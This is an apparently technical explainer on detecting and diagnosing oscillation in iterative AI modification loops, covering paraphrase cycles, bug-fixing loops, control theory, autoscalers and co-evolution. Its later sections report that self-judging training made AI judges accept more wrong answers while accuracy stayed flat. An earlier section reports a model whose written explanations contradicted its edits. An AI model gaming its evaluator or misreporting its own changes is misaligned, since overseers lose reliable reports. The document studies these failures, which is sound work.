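To check whether a dip could be due to chance, an investigator can shuffle the order of the versions many times and recompute the dip each time, which is D₁ − D₂ for a cycle of length 2. If a run contains five copies of A and five of B, only two of the 252 possible orders alternate perfectly, a probability of 0.8%. With two copies of each, the probability is two in six, or 33%. The sequence A B A B is therefore weak evidence of regular alternation, although an exact return to a long program is unlikely to be a coincidence.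 The test should use the dip rather than D₂ alone, because any gradually changing sequence has a smaller D₂ than its shuffled copies.

Some loops begin to cycle only after a long search, so the test is worth repeating on the last part of the run. The test also needs to cover several lags, with a correction for the number of tests.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Repeated paraphrasing is a simple setting for studying these cycles. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The study used 1,000 English sentences and eight models. It measured similarity at lag 2 as

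τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_{M−2})] / (M − 2),

where T₁ is the first paraphrase and M is the number of rounds. A value of 1 means that every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Six of the models scored between 0.60, for Llama 3 70B, and 0.86, for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o scored 0.81.

These values alone can't establish a cycle, since τ equals 1 − D₂ and slow rewriting can also produce 0.8. The distance grids are better evidence because they show that paraphrases from even rounds resembled one another, as did those from odd rounds. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt that required varied vocabulary and sentence structure, paraphrases two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, as expected for a cycle of length 2.

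The pattern persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, when they alternated among four models, and when they made small changes to the text. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The texts tended to return to the same two groups, which fits the definition of a limit cycle. When the prompt also included the previous paraphrase and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps, which a test at lag 2 alone would have missed.

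Other tasks gave similar scores for τ on paragraphs, with 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. The last two are weaker evidence than they seem because their prompts make the text change language or style each round, which builds in some similarity at lag 2. The high translation score shows that the round trip had nearly settled, not that the model was reversing its own choices.

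The selection method probably strengthened the cycles. In the main experiment, each round generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. Picking one at random reduced the periodicity.

### What newer experiments found

Geng and colleagues repeated the paraphrasing experiment with single sentences and exact matching. When models always chose the most probable next token, they soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

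With random sampling, runs kept producing new sentences for much longer. GPT-4o-mini rephrased 150 sentences from each of three collections 500 times. Between rounds 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the runs still produced at least one new sentence, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because exact matching counts a sentence with one new word as new, even if it belongs to the same group of near-identical paraphrases. Alternating GPT-4o-mini with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, still led to repeated sentences within 50 rounds.

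By contrast, Wu and colleagues saw no persistent oscillation when they asked GPT-5.5 to improve abstracts at temperature 0. An abstract first came back unchanged after an average of 2.6 rounds. One difference is that their prompt told the model to leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary synonyms, whereas a paraphrase request requires a change. At the default temperature, 44% of the abstracts still changed in the last round, though only slightly.

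Wu and colleagues counted a text as approximately settled when the edit distance stayed below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3% for two rounds in a row. This rule is reasonable for prose, but it can miss a cycle of small edits. If rounds alternately add and remove the same word in a 500-word prompt, the prompt counts as settled even though it never stops changing. The lag-2 score can falsely indicate a cycle when edits are small. If consecutive versions differ by only 0.7%, τ is about 0.98 or higher whether or not there is a cycle.

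The wording of the request also mattered for code. Peitek and colleagues had GPT-5.1 make 230 Java files more readable over five rounds, using three starting versions of each file and three prompts. With a general request, the share of unchanged lines in the original files rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. When the prompt emphasised variable and function names, renaming still affected about 20% of lines in the later rounds, and some names switched back and forth. When it emphasised comments, changes decreased over time, but the average similarities suggested some alternation there too. Averages over many files can hide cycles in individual files, so each run needs to be tested for cycles separately.

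### Cycles in repeated bug fixing

A cycle mainly reduces variety in the paraphrasing experiments, but in code it can switch a program between working and failing. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied loops in which a language model searches a program for bugs, edits it, and receives the edited program with the same request. They used 20 programming-contest problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some incorrect. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests within the time limit. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, both small, and neither was given earlier versions or test results.

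The researchers looked for cycles at temperature 0 and stopped each run when a version reappeared. Some runs ended at a fixed point because the model reported no bugs. Others did so because the model proposed replacing a line with an identical line or tried to edit text that wasn't in the program. A stable version is therefore not necessarily one the model considers correct.

One cycle involved a line that calculates the length of part of a web address. In the first round, Gemini changed "l - k + 1" to "l - k", and in the next it changed it back. In both rounds, its written explanation supported the opposite of the edit it made, so anyone reading only the descriptions in the log would misunderstand what had changed. The two versions differ by four characters, so in any program longer than 200 characters the normalized edit distance would be under 0.02.

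Cycles could consist entirely of correct programs, entirely of incorrect ones, or of both. In a mixed cycle of length 2, the program is correct every other round, so whether the final program is correct depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or even number of rounds.

Small edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need a second edit elsewhere to compensate for it. They also suggest that a model tends to favour one way of solving a problem and keeps finding fault with a program that solves it another way. The model also wrote out its reasoning before making small edits, but adding this step to whole-file rewrites did not make them cycle as much as small edits did. The comparison still does not isolate the effect of edit size, because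 the small-edit prompt allowed only one bug fix per round and the whole-file prompt had no such limit.

### Repair and damage rates

Whether repeated fixing helps depends on two rates. The repair rate a is the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct in one round, and the damage rate b is the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect. If c is the share of correct programs now, the share after the next round is

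c′ = (1 − b)c + a(1 − c).

The share stops changing when c′ = c, which means that repairs and damage balance. Solving for c gives

long-run share of correct programs = a/(a + b).

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured both rates over runs of up to 100 rounds. The table shows their results for Gemini at temperature 0.7, with the long-run share calculated from the formula.

| Type of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate a | Damage rate b | Long-run share correct |
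|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Correct | 0.020 | 0.216 | 8% |
| Small | Incorrect | 0.007 | 0.187 | 4% |
| Whole file | Correct | 0.003 | 0.015 | 17% |
| Whole file | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.005 | 44% |

If all programs start out correct, then at the rates in the first row, 78% would be correct after one round, 32% after five and 15% after ten, before the share levels off at about 8%. Whole-file rewriting does damage much more slowly. At the rates in the third row, the share of correct programs would take about 38 rounds to fall halfway to its long-run level.

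The formula assumes that a and b are constant, so every incorrect program has the same chance of repair in every round, whatever its history. But with small edits, the repair rate was almost three times as high in runs that began with correct programs, so the assumption doesn't hold. The likely reason is that a program that recently worked may need only one bad edit undone, while one that never worked may need a different algorithm. The 8% therefore illustrates what these rates imply and is not a forecast. The whole-file estimates are even rougher, because their rates are so small that rounding removes much of their precision.

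The same comparison can be made before another round of blind fixing, which raises the share of correct programs only if that share is currently below a/(a + b). If half the programs are correct and the rates in the first row apply, the next round will repair 1% of all programs and break almost 11%.

These rates come from small models prompted to find fault. Peitek and colleagues ran existing tests on 154 of their Java files and found that GPT-5.1 lowered the pass rate by less than one percentage point per round. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the bug-fixing study counts a program as incorrect if it fails one test out of 23, even though it passed most of its tests. In the Java study, GPT-5.1 was also told to improve readability rather than fix bugs. Each loop therefore needs its own estimates of a and b, which requires checking programs that were already correct as well as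 incorrect ones. A loop that runs tests and discards failing candidates can prevent much of this damage.

### Reversals that are not waste

Returning to an earlier version can be the right decision, for instance when new evidence shows that a change was a false commit. Counting reversals can therefore mislead, as a dispute about Wikipedia's bots shows. Volunteers run these programs to make routine edits to the encyclopedia. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) counted how often the bots undid one another's edits during Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, each bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times on average, while each human editor reversed other humans' edits three times on average. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years, which the paper interpreted as conflict.

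In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) re-examined the reversals by reading the edit summaries and looking into what the bots were supposed to do. They found that most reversals were routine maintenance. Many involved redirects, which send readers from one page title to another. When editors rename an article, a bot updates the redirects that point to it. If the editors later restore the old name, a bot changes the redirects back. The log then contains an exact return to an earlier version, but both edits were correct when the bots made them. Genuine fights between bots occurred but were rare.

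When a modification loop returns to an earlier version, the equivalent check is to find out what changed between the two visits. If the tasks, data or evidence changed, the reversal may be sensible. Repeated reversals with no such change are oscillation, and the next step is to find the cause.

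## Finding the cause of an oscillation

Three common causes of oscillation are overreaction to noise, delay between a change and its measured effect, and mutual adaptation between a system and its evaluator. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, making smaller changes reduces oscillation caused by noise or delay, but may only slow oscillation caused by mutual adaptation.

### Overcorrecting for noise

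The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated overcorrection with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target and moves the funnel after each drop to improve the aim. According to the Deming Institute, he called it "tampering" to make changes without first studying why the results vary.

Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes four rules for positioning the funnel from Deming's 1986 book. Under the first, the funnel stays where it is. Under the second, it moves by the full size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, so if a marble lands 3 cm to the right, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left. But if the aim was correct and the marble missed by chance, the next one will land 3 cm too far left on average.

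To work out the damage, let aₜ be the distance between the aim and the target, and let eₜ be a random error with variance s². The marble lands at zₜ = aₜ + eₜ. If each correction removes a fraction K of the last miss, the next aim is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − Kzₜ = (1 − K)aₜ − Keₜ.

The new error is independent of the current aim, so the variance A of the aim settles where

A = (1 − K)²A + K²s², which gives A = Ks²/(2 − K).

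Adding the marble's own variance gives the variance of the results:

Var(z) = A + s² = 2s²/(2 − K).

| Fraction corrected, K | Variance of results | Correlation between successive aims | Correlation between successive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s² | aim never moves | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 s² | 0.8 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 s² | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 s² | 0 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 s² | −0.5 | −0.75 |

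Full correction (K = 1) doubles the variance. When K is above 1, each correction overshoots, so successive aims tend to fall on opposite sides of the target. When K is 2 or more, the variance grows without limit.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes volunteers firing a catapult at a distance of 80 inches. Their shots varied most when they adjusted the catapult as they thought necessary, even though somebody's hand slipped on one of the shots without adjustment.

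A modification loop can make the same mistake with any setting it adjusts after each result. Suppose an agent should pass 20% of requests to a human. Each day it checks 50 requests and adjusts its threshold to correct for the full difference between that day's share and 20%. Sampling alone gives the daily share a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the corrections raise this to 8.0. In the log, the agent would appear to become more cautious and then less cautious, and each change would have a plausible reason.

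The telltale sign is a negative correlation between successive errors, which equals −K/2 in this model. With full correction, about 25 rounds give an 80% chance of detecting it. With K = 0.2, it takes about 600 rounds, but such small corrections raise the standard deviation by only 5%. To confirm the cause, an investigator can freeze the setting and check whether the results vary less. Detecting a halving of the variance this way takes roughly 60 rounds with corrections and 60 without.

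Leaving the setting alone is the best policy only if the process itself is stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that Deming's situation is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked well for decades. A small addition to the model explains the disagreement. If the aim also drifts by a random amount with variance w² each round, its variance becomes

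A = (K²s² + w²)/(K(2 − K)).

With no correction, the variance now grows without limit. The best K is (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2, where q = w²/s². This is about 0.1 when each round's drift is a tenth the size of the noise, and 0.62 when the two are equal. An agent whose users keep changing what they ask for therefore needs some correction, but less than the full error.

Another remedy is a dead band, a range of errors that the loop ignores. If the loop ignores errors smaller than 2s, a correctly set system triggers a correction in only about 5% of rounds. But the errors outside the band average 2.4s in size, so fully correcting one would move the setting far off target, and the next result would probably fall outside the band too. The loop should measure again before changing anything, or correct only part of the error. When a loop chooses between whole versions, the margin by which a candidate must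 win serves as the dead band.

### Acting on delayed results

Delay can cause a cycle even when there is no noise. User complaints may arrive days after the change that caused them, or a loop may run several evaluations in parallel and write its next change before the latest scores are in.

In the simplest model, x is the distance of some quantity from its target. An on-off controller can only push up or down with strength d. Each push changes x at a rate of kd, where k is the gain, and takes effect after a delay L:

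dx/dt = −kd × sign(x(t − L)).

The cycle has four stages:

1. At time 0, x rises past the target. The controller reverses its push, but the old push keeps acting until time L, when x reaches kdL.
2. x falls at rate kd and is back at the target at time 2L.
3. The controller reverses again, but x keeps falling until time 3L, when it reaches −kdL.
4. x rises to the target at time 4L, and the cycle starts again.

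The oscillation has period 4L and amplitude kdL. It is a limit cycle because the overshoot after each crossing depends on k, d and L, not on where the loop started.

A loop that works in rounds has a slightly longer cycle. If it moves a setting by one fixed step per round, based on a result from m rounds ago, the period is 4m + 2 rounds and the setting moves over a range of 2m + 1 steps. Suppose a coding agent changes the share of its edits that it sends for human review by 2 percentage points a day, and complaints arrive three days late. The share will cycle every 14 days over a range of 14 points. With no delay, m is 0 and the setting alternates between two values.

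Real loops are often too complicated to follow stage by stage. Engineers then use the describing-function method, which treats the oscillation as a sine wave and asks when it can sustain itself:

1. Let x = A sin(ωt). The controller's output is a square wave of height d, whose main sine component has amplitude 4d/π.
2. Accumulation multiplies that amplitude by k/ω and shifts the wave back by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2. The delay shifts it by a further ωL.
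3. Because the controller pushes against the error, the wave sustains itself when these shifts add up to half a cycle: π/2 + ωL = π. This gives ω = π/(2L), and the period 2π/ω is again 4L.
4. The wave must also return with the same amplitude, so A = (4d/π)(k/ω) = 8kdL/π², or about 0.81kdL.

The describing-function method gives the exact period but an amplitude that is 19% too low. The true oscillation is a triangular wave, which is the sum of a main sine wave and faster sine waves with 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on of its amplitude. The faster waves all peak when the main wave does, so the triangle is 1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + … = π²/8 times as tall as the main wave alone. The method ignores the faster waves, which lowers the amplitude but doesn't affect the period, because they all cross zero whenever the main wave does.

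Correcting in proportion to the error can let the swings die out, but the safe size of a correction shrinks with the delay. If a loop corrects a fraction K of the error from m rounds ago, it settles only if

K < 2 sin(π/(4m + 2)).

The limit is 2 with no delay (as in the funnel model), 1 with a delay of one round, and 0.45 with a delay of three rounds.

A delayed loop usually drifts one way for several rounds and then the other, so successive errors are similar, unlike errors caused by overcorrecting for noise. Halving an on-off controller's step should halve the swing and leave the period unchanged. Adding one round of delay should lengthen the period by four rounds.

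### Hysteresis, waiting periods and the Kubernetes autoscaler

Hysteresis means using a different threshold for each direction of switching. An agent might turn on extra checks when its error rate exceeds 7% and turn them off only when it falls below 5%, so small fluctuations around 6% have no effect.

Hysteresis makes delay-driven cycles less frequent but does not end them. If the controller in the model reverses only when x is a distance h beyond the target, the amplitude rises to kdL + h and the period to 4L + 4h/(kd). Ending the cycle requires a dead band in which the controller doesn't push. After entering the band, x moves kdL before the last push wears off, so it stops inside it if the band is wider than kdL.

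A waiting period delays the next change until the effect of the last one is visible. The loop can then overshoot by at most one step, and it settles if the dead band is wider than a step.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of computers, combines several of these remedies. Its autoscaler changes the number of copies of a program as demand changes. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it checks the load every 15 seconds by default and calculates

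desired copies = current copies × measured load / target load,

rounded up. Load can fluctuate quickly and new copies take time to start, so following this formula exactly could make the autoscaler add and remove copies repeatedly.

A dead band filters out small differences. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-4951* gives the example of 100 copies with a load 7% above target. The formula yields 107 copies, but the autoscaler makes no change because the default tolerance is 10%.

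The autoscaler also accounts for changes that have not yet had an effect. When calculating whether to add copies, it treats those still starting as if they carried no load. Suppose four running copies are at 150% of the target load and two more are starting. The average over all six is 100%, so the autoscaler adds none. If it used only the running copies' load, the formula would give a total of nine.

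The third remedy is the stabilization window. Before removing copies, the autoscaler follows the highest of its recommendations from the last 300 seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-853* (2019) gives an example with ten copies, one check per minute and a ten-minute window. The first ten recommendations are 10, 9, 8, 9, 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 and 8. The highest is 10, so the autoscaler keeps all ten copies. A minute later, the 10 drops out of the window and a recommendation of 7 enters. The highest is now 9, so the autoscaler removes one copy. Following every recommendation would have caused nine changes instead of one.

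The default settings have no waiting period for adding copies. This suits a busy website, where too few copies can slow the service and too many only cost money. A modification loop can similarly restore a safeguard immediately but require several consistent evaluations before relaxing one. The waiting period for removing copies filters out only dips in load shorter than itself, so its length should depend on how long the unwanted fluctuations last.

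### When the system and its evaluator both change

A system can also oscillate because its evaluator or opponent adapts to it. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the move that beats the other's current move. If the opponent starts with rock, the system plays paper, the opponent scissors, the system rock, the opponent paper, the system scissors, and the opponent rock again. Each switch turns a loss into a win, but every move still beats one move, loses to another and draws with itself.

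Some adaptive systems move away from a solution even when one exists. Let one program adjust x to make f(x, y) = xy smaller, while another adjusts y to make it larger. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size h at the same time,

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) per step. With h = 0.1, the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps and ends each circle 37% farther away. With h = 0.01, the distance grows by only 3% per circle, but the pair never gets closer. If the programs take turns, the distance stops growing but the circling continues.

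One remedy is for each program to respond to where the other would be after its next step. Each step then multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 − h² + h⁴), which is below 1 for any h between 0 and 1, so both programs approach the solution.

Similar situations arise in self-improving language models. *J-Zero* (2026) trains three parts in turn. A challenger learns to write tasks that the solver scores poorly on, the solver learns to raise its score from a judge, and the judge learns from pairs of answers produced during training. A rise in the solver's score could mean that the solver improved, the tasks became easier, or the judge became more lenient. This design doesn't necessarily cycle, but it's impossible to tell from its scores alone whether it does.

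*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) reports that cycling was a persistent problem in earlier experiments with competing robots. The robots improved at first, then began to abandon and rediscover the same strategies.

### Playing against frozen earlier versions

The standard test for such cycles is to save every version of both sides and play each one against the other side's earlier versions. Cliff and Miller introduced a way to plot such results in 1995. The table shows the results for the rock-paper-scissors example, including games against later opponents.

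| System version | Opponent 1: rock | Opponent 2: scissors | Opponent 3: paper | Opponent 4: rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paper | win | loss | draw | win |
| 2: rock | draw | win | loss | draw |
| 3: scissors | loss | draw | win | loss |
| 4: paper | win | loss | draw | win |

During the run, the loop had only the results on the diagonal, which were all wins. The first column shows that version 3 lost to an opponent that version 1 had beaten. Version 4 has the same results as version 1, which suggests that the system returned to version 1's strategy.

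Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, distinguishes three kinds of progress that such tests can confuse:

- Local progress is better performance against current opponents.
- Historical progress is better performance against earlier opponents.
- Global progress is better performance against all possible opponents.

The rock-paper-scissors system makes local progress every round but no historical or global progress. Miconi says that treating historical progress as global progress is like using a training set as a test set, because the system has already adapted to its earlier opponents.

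In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano that shows the difference between progress against past opponents and global progress. Predators and prey that also faced earlier champions during evolution became better at beating their predecessors' opponents. But in some comparisons, they lost to individuals from a run without those earlier champions. Estimating global progress therefore requires opponents from independent runs.

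Playing every version against every other soon takes a lot of computation. Two sides with 500 versions each need 250,000 games. Miconi and Channon tested only every tenth champion, which reduced this to 2,500 and made long-term trends easier to see. But sampling can miss a short cycle. For example, if a system alternates between two versions, every tenth one will be the same. Games with random outcomes also need to be repeated, or a lucky win followed by an ordinary loss will look like a lost ability.

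Playing earlier opponents during training can prevent cycles as well as detect them. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) has language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. Each new program plays the champions of all previous rounds, which keeps the process from cycling.

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four ways of choosing opponents for simulated predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each. The simplest method picked opponents at random from an archive of past champions. Two others made the archive more selective or more varied. The fourth, the Generalist method, trained copies of existing robots against ten opponents, then tested them against all 80 opponents and kept only those that outperformed existing robots.

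All four methods led to progress overall, but only the Generalist method improved consistently in every phase. In the final comparison, 40 champion predators competed against 40 champion prey, drawn from all the methods. On a scale where 1 means immediate capture, the Generalist predators averaged 0.57 and those from the simple archive 0.28. The Generalist prey also did best among the prey. The extra opponents work like a held-out set, although the method reuses them for selection. Even a strong champion could have a specific weakness, such as the Generalist predator that spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth.

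### Judges with the same blind spots

Testing a system against frozen judges can fail when the judges all accept the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those judgements. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

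Freezing the original judge did not reveal the problem. On a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so it rated later versions of the model higher. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all of them agreed, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

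The accuracy was low partly because the experiment prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. When Zhou allowed reasoning, the model started with 84% of its answers correct, and after training the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points. If a share c of answers is correct, this gap can't exceed 1 − c, because a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. The results also varied between runs. With a Gemma model, acceptance rose substantially in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

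The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the answer. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. In a programming experiment, it made the smallest judge less reliable. Frozen judges are therefore useful for finding cycles, but showing that a system has improved also requires independently checked answers.

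### Replacing the evaluator in stages

A fixed evaluator can't cycle with the system, but it also can't improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let both change, but not at the same time. Their system searches among coding agents that can edit their own code and the code of their evaluators:

1. Freeze one evaluator and use it to score the task agents throughout a stage.
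2. Meanwhile, develop challengers and test them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known correct judgements.
3. At the end of the stage, replace the evaluator only if a challenger has a higher estimated score on the anchor.
4. Delete all scores that depended on the old evaluator, keep the rest, and begin the next stage.

The estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the evaluator's success rate, so it is lower when the sample is small. An evaluator that judges 9 of 10 examples correctly gets 0.64, while one that judges 45 of 50 correctly gets about 0.80.

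If the anchor scores were exact, each new evaluator would score higher than the one it replaced, so a discarded evaluator could never return and a rock-paper-scissors cycle would be impossible. In practice the scores are estimates, and if each may be wrong by up to η, a new evaluator can be worse than the one it replaced by up to 2η. Evaluators may also overfit the anchor, because every replacement decision uses it.

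Deleting old scores prevents a delay in which a discarded evaluator's judgements continue to guide the search. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the evaluator was replaced, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.90. When they deleted the scores, the correlation settled well below 1. The stages between replacements get longer as the search goes on, which limits the amount of rescoring. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the previous one, rescoring adds at most 2B evaluations to a budget of B.

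On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches also used the benchmark's own tests. The percentages are consistent with 92 and 84 successes in 112 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.5 points, so the 7.1-point lead is encouraging but could be due to chance.

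In a paper-writing experiment, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers from the new system and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator system, at a similar search cost. All four accepted more of the new system's papers. But no human reviewers read the papers, and Zhou's results show that AI judges can agree on wrong answers.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in the reviewers. The fixed-evaluator system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The new system rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but its accuracy on the labelled papers was 80%, somewhat lower than that of the fixed-evaluator system's reviewer. Because this reward changes the rule for replacing evaluators, it removes the guarantee that their anchor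 scores keep rising.

### Choosing an experiment

An investigator should change one thing at a time, because an oscillation can have several causes. If none of the experiments below affects the cycle, the proposer's instructions may be the cause. A loop that requires a change every round, like the paraphrasing loops described earlier, can cycle without noise, delay or an adapting evaluator. The investigator can test for this by allowing the proposer to leave a version unchanged. A loop can also oscillate while making progress, so finding the cause does not show whether the run is worthwhile.

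| Sign in the log | Likely cause | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Successive errors tend to have opposite signs, and corrections often reverse the previous one | Overcorrection of noise | Freeze the setting for several rounds. The results should vary less. |
| The setting moves one way for several rounds, then the other, with a regular period | Delay | Halve the step size of an on-off controller. The swing should halve and the period should stay the same. Then add one round of delay, which should lengthen the period by about four rounds. |
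| New versions beat current opponents but lose to older ones, or scores jump when the evaluator changes | Mutual adaptation | Play saved versions of both sides against one another, then freeze the evaluator and continue the loop. The cycle should stop. |

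## Distinguishing directed change from a random walk

A run that never returns to an earlier version may still be churning, because its changes can lack a consistent direction. An investigator can check for this by comparing the system's distance from its starting version with the total size of the changes it made along the way.

### Net distance and path length

The net distance runs from the first version straight to the last. The path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive versions. For versions S₀ to Sₙ, the ratio is

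R = d(S₀, Sₙ) / [d(S₀, S₁) + d(S₁, S₂) + … + d(Sₙ₋₁, Sₙ)].

| 100 steps of length 1 | Net distance | R |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 100 | 1 |
| Each in an independent random direction | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Back and forth between two versions | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

After 100 steps of length 1, the squared distance from the start is 100 (the sum of the squared step lengths) plus twice the dot product of each pair of steps. When the steps are independent and have no preferred direction, those products average zero, so the typical distance is √100, or 10.

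If the steps have unequal lengths d₁ to dₙ, the typical net distance of a random walk is √(d₁² + … + dₙ²). A single large rewrite can therefore raise R on its own. With 99 steps of length 1 and one of length 30, a random walk has a path length of 129 and a typical net distance of 32, so R is about 0.24, compared with 0.1 for 100 equal steps.

Chance also matters more when few settings change. If a loop moves a single setting up or down by one unit at random, the setting ends at least 20 units from its start about 6% of the time after 100 steps. Shuffling the steps can't test for this, because they add up to the same total in any order. For numerical settings, an investigator can instead reverse the sign of each step at random, recompute the net distance, and repeat this many times to see how often it is at least as large as in the real run.

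Weak directed change takes many steps to distinguish from a random walk. If each step has length 1 and the steps average m in one direction, the expected squared net distance after n steps is n + n(n − 1)m². For m = 0.1, the typical distance after 100 steps is 14, not much more than the 10 of a random walk. After 1,000 steps it is 105, compared with 32. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, describes the same effect in fossils, where a weak but persistent trend looks like noise until it is measured over a long interval.

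### Path length as a guide to step size

CMA-ES, or covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is an optimizer that uses this idea while it runs. In each round, it draws candidates from a normal distribution around a central point and moves the centre towards the best ones. It also has to decide how widely to spread the candidates, which it does by adjusting a step size σ. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) explains the method, called cumulative step-size adaptation. The optimizer keeps a fading sum of its recent moves, the evolution path p:

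p′ = (1 − c)p + √(c(2 − c)) z

z = √μ × C^(−1/2) × (m′ − m)/σ

Here m and m′ are the old and new centres, C is the covariance matrix that gives the distribution its shape, and μ is the effective number of candidates averaged into the new centre. If the candidates are selected at random, the scaling makes each coordinate of z a standard normal variable. The constant c controls how fast the weight on old moves shrinks, and the last 1/c rounds carry about 63% of the total weight.

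The squares of the two coefficients, (1 − c)² and c(2 − c), add up to 1. As *Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on Linear Functions* (2012) notes, this keeps the path's distribution standard normal under random selection. Its expected length E is then known in advance and is roughly √n for n settings. The optimizer compares the actual length with E:

σ′ = σ × exp[(c/d)(‖p‖/E − 1)],

where d is a damping constant of about 1. There are three outcomes:

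- A path longer than E means that recent steps point in similar directions. Fewer, longer steps would cover the same ground, so σ rises.
- A path shorter than E means that the steps cancel one another, so σ falls.
- A path of length E leaves σ unchanged.

Suppose c = 0.1, d = 1, and every step has the length expected under random selection. If all the steps point the same way, the path grows to 4.4 times the length expected under random selection, and σ then rises by 40% per round. If the steps alternate between opposite directions, the path shrinks to 0.23 times that length, and σ then falls by 7% per round.

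For CMA-ES, a path about as long as a random walk's is the desired result. It means the step size suits the problem, and the search can make steady progress while each step is roughly perpendicular to the last. A value of R near the random-walk level over a few rounds therefore does not prove random drift.

The overall path length can also miss directed change in a single setting. On a linear function, selection acts on one coordinate and the others move at random. With 100 settings, the squared path length averages 100 under random selection, with a standard deviation of 14. One setting's component would have to reach about five times its usual size to raise the total by two standard deviations, so important settings need their own tests. The rule also fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when scores are very noisy, as *The CMA Evolution Strategy* acknowledges.

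### Pflug's test and its unreliable sign

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves a model's parameters in small steps using noisy estimates of the gradient. With a constant step size γ, the parameters approach the optimum quickly and then fluctuate around it. In 1983, Pflug proposed detecting this shift by taking the inner product of each gradient estimate with the next and averaging the results. A positive average suggests that the parameters are still approaching the optimum, while a negative one suggests that they are fluctuating around it and that γ should be reduced.

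Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, confirmed that the expected product has the right sign in both phases. But after settling, the expected product is proportional to γ, while the noise in the average depends only on the number of steps. A reliable sign therefore requires more than about 1/γ² steps, although settling takes only about 1/γ. For a simple class of problems, they proved that with fewer steps and a small γ, the sign is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

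The simplest case has one parameter and a curvature of 1, and is the same as the funnel model described earlier, with K = γ. Once the parameter has settled, successive gradients have a correlation of −γ/2. Detecting this correlation with 80% probability takes about 25/γ² steps. For γ = 0.01, this is 250,000 steps, although 90% of the initial error has disappeared after 230.

Pesme and colleagues also ran the test on a regression problem with 20 parameters and a million data points. Even with a 10,000-step wait before acting, the test reduced the step size far too often and left it close to zero.

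Their alternative measures the distance from the point where the step size last changed. At first, the expected squared distance after n steps is approximately

An² + Bn,

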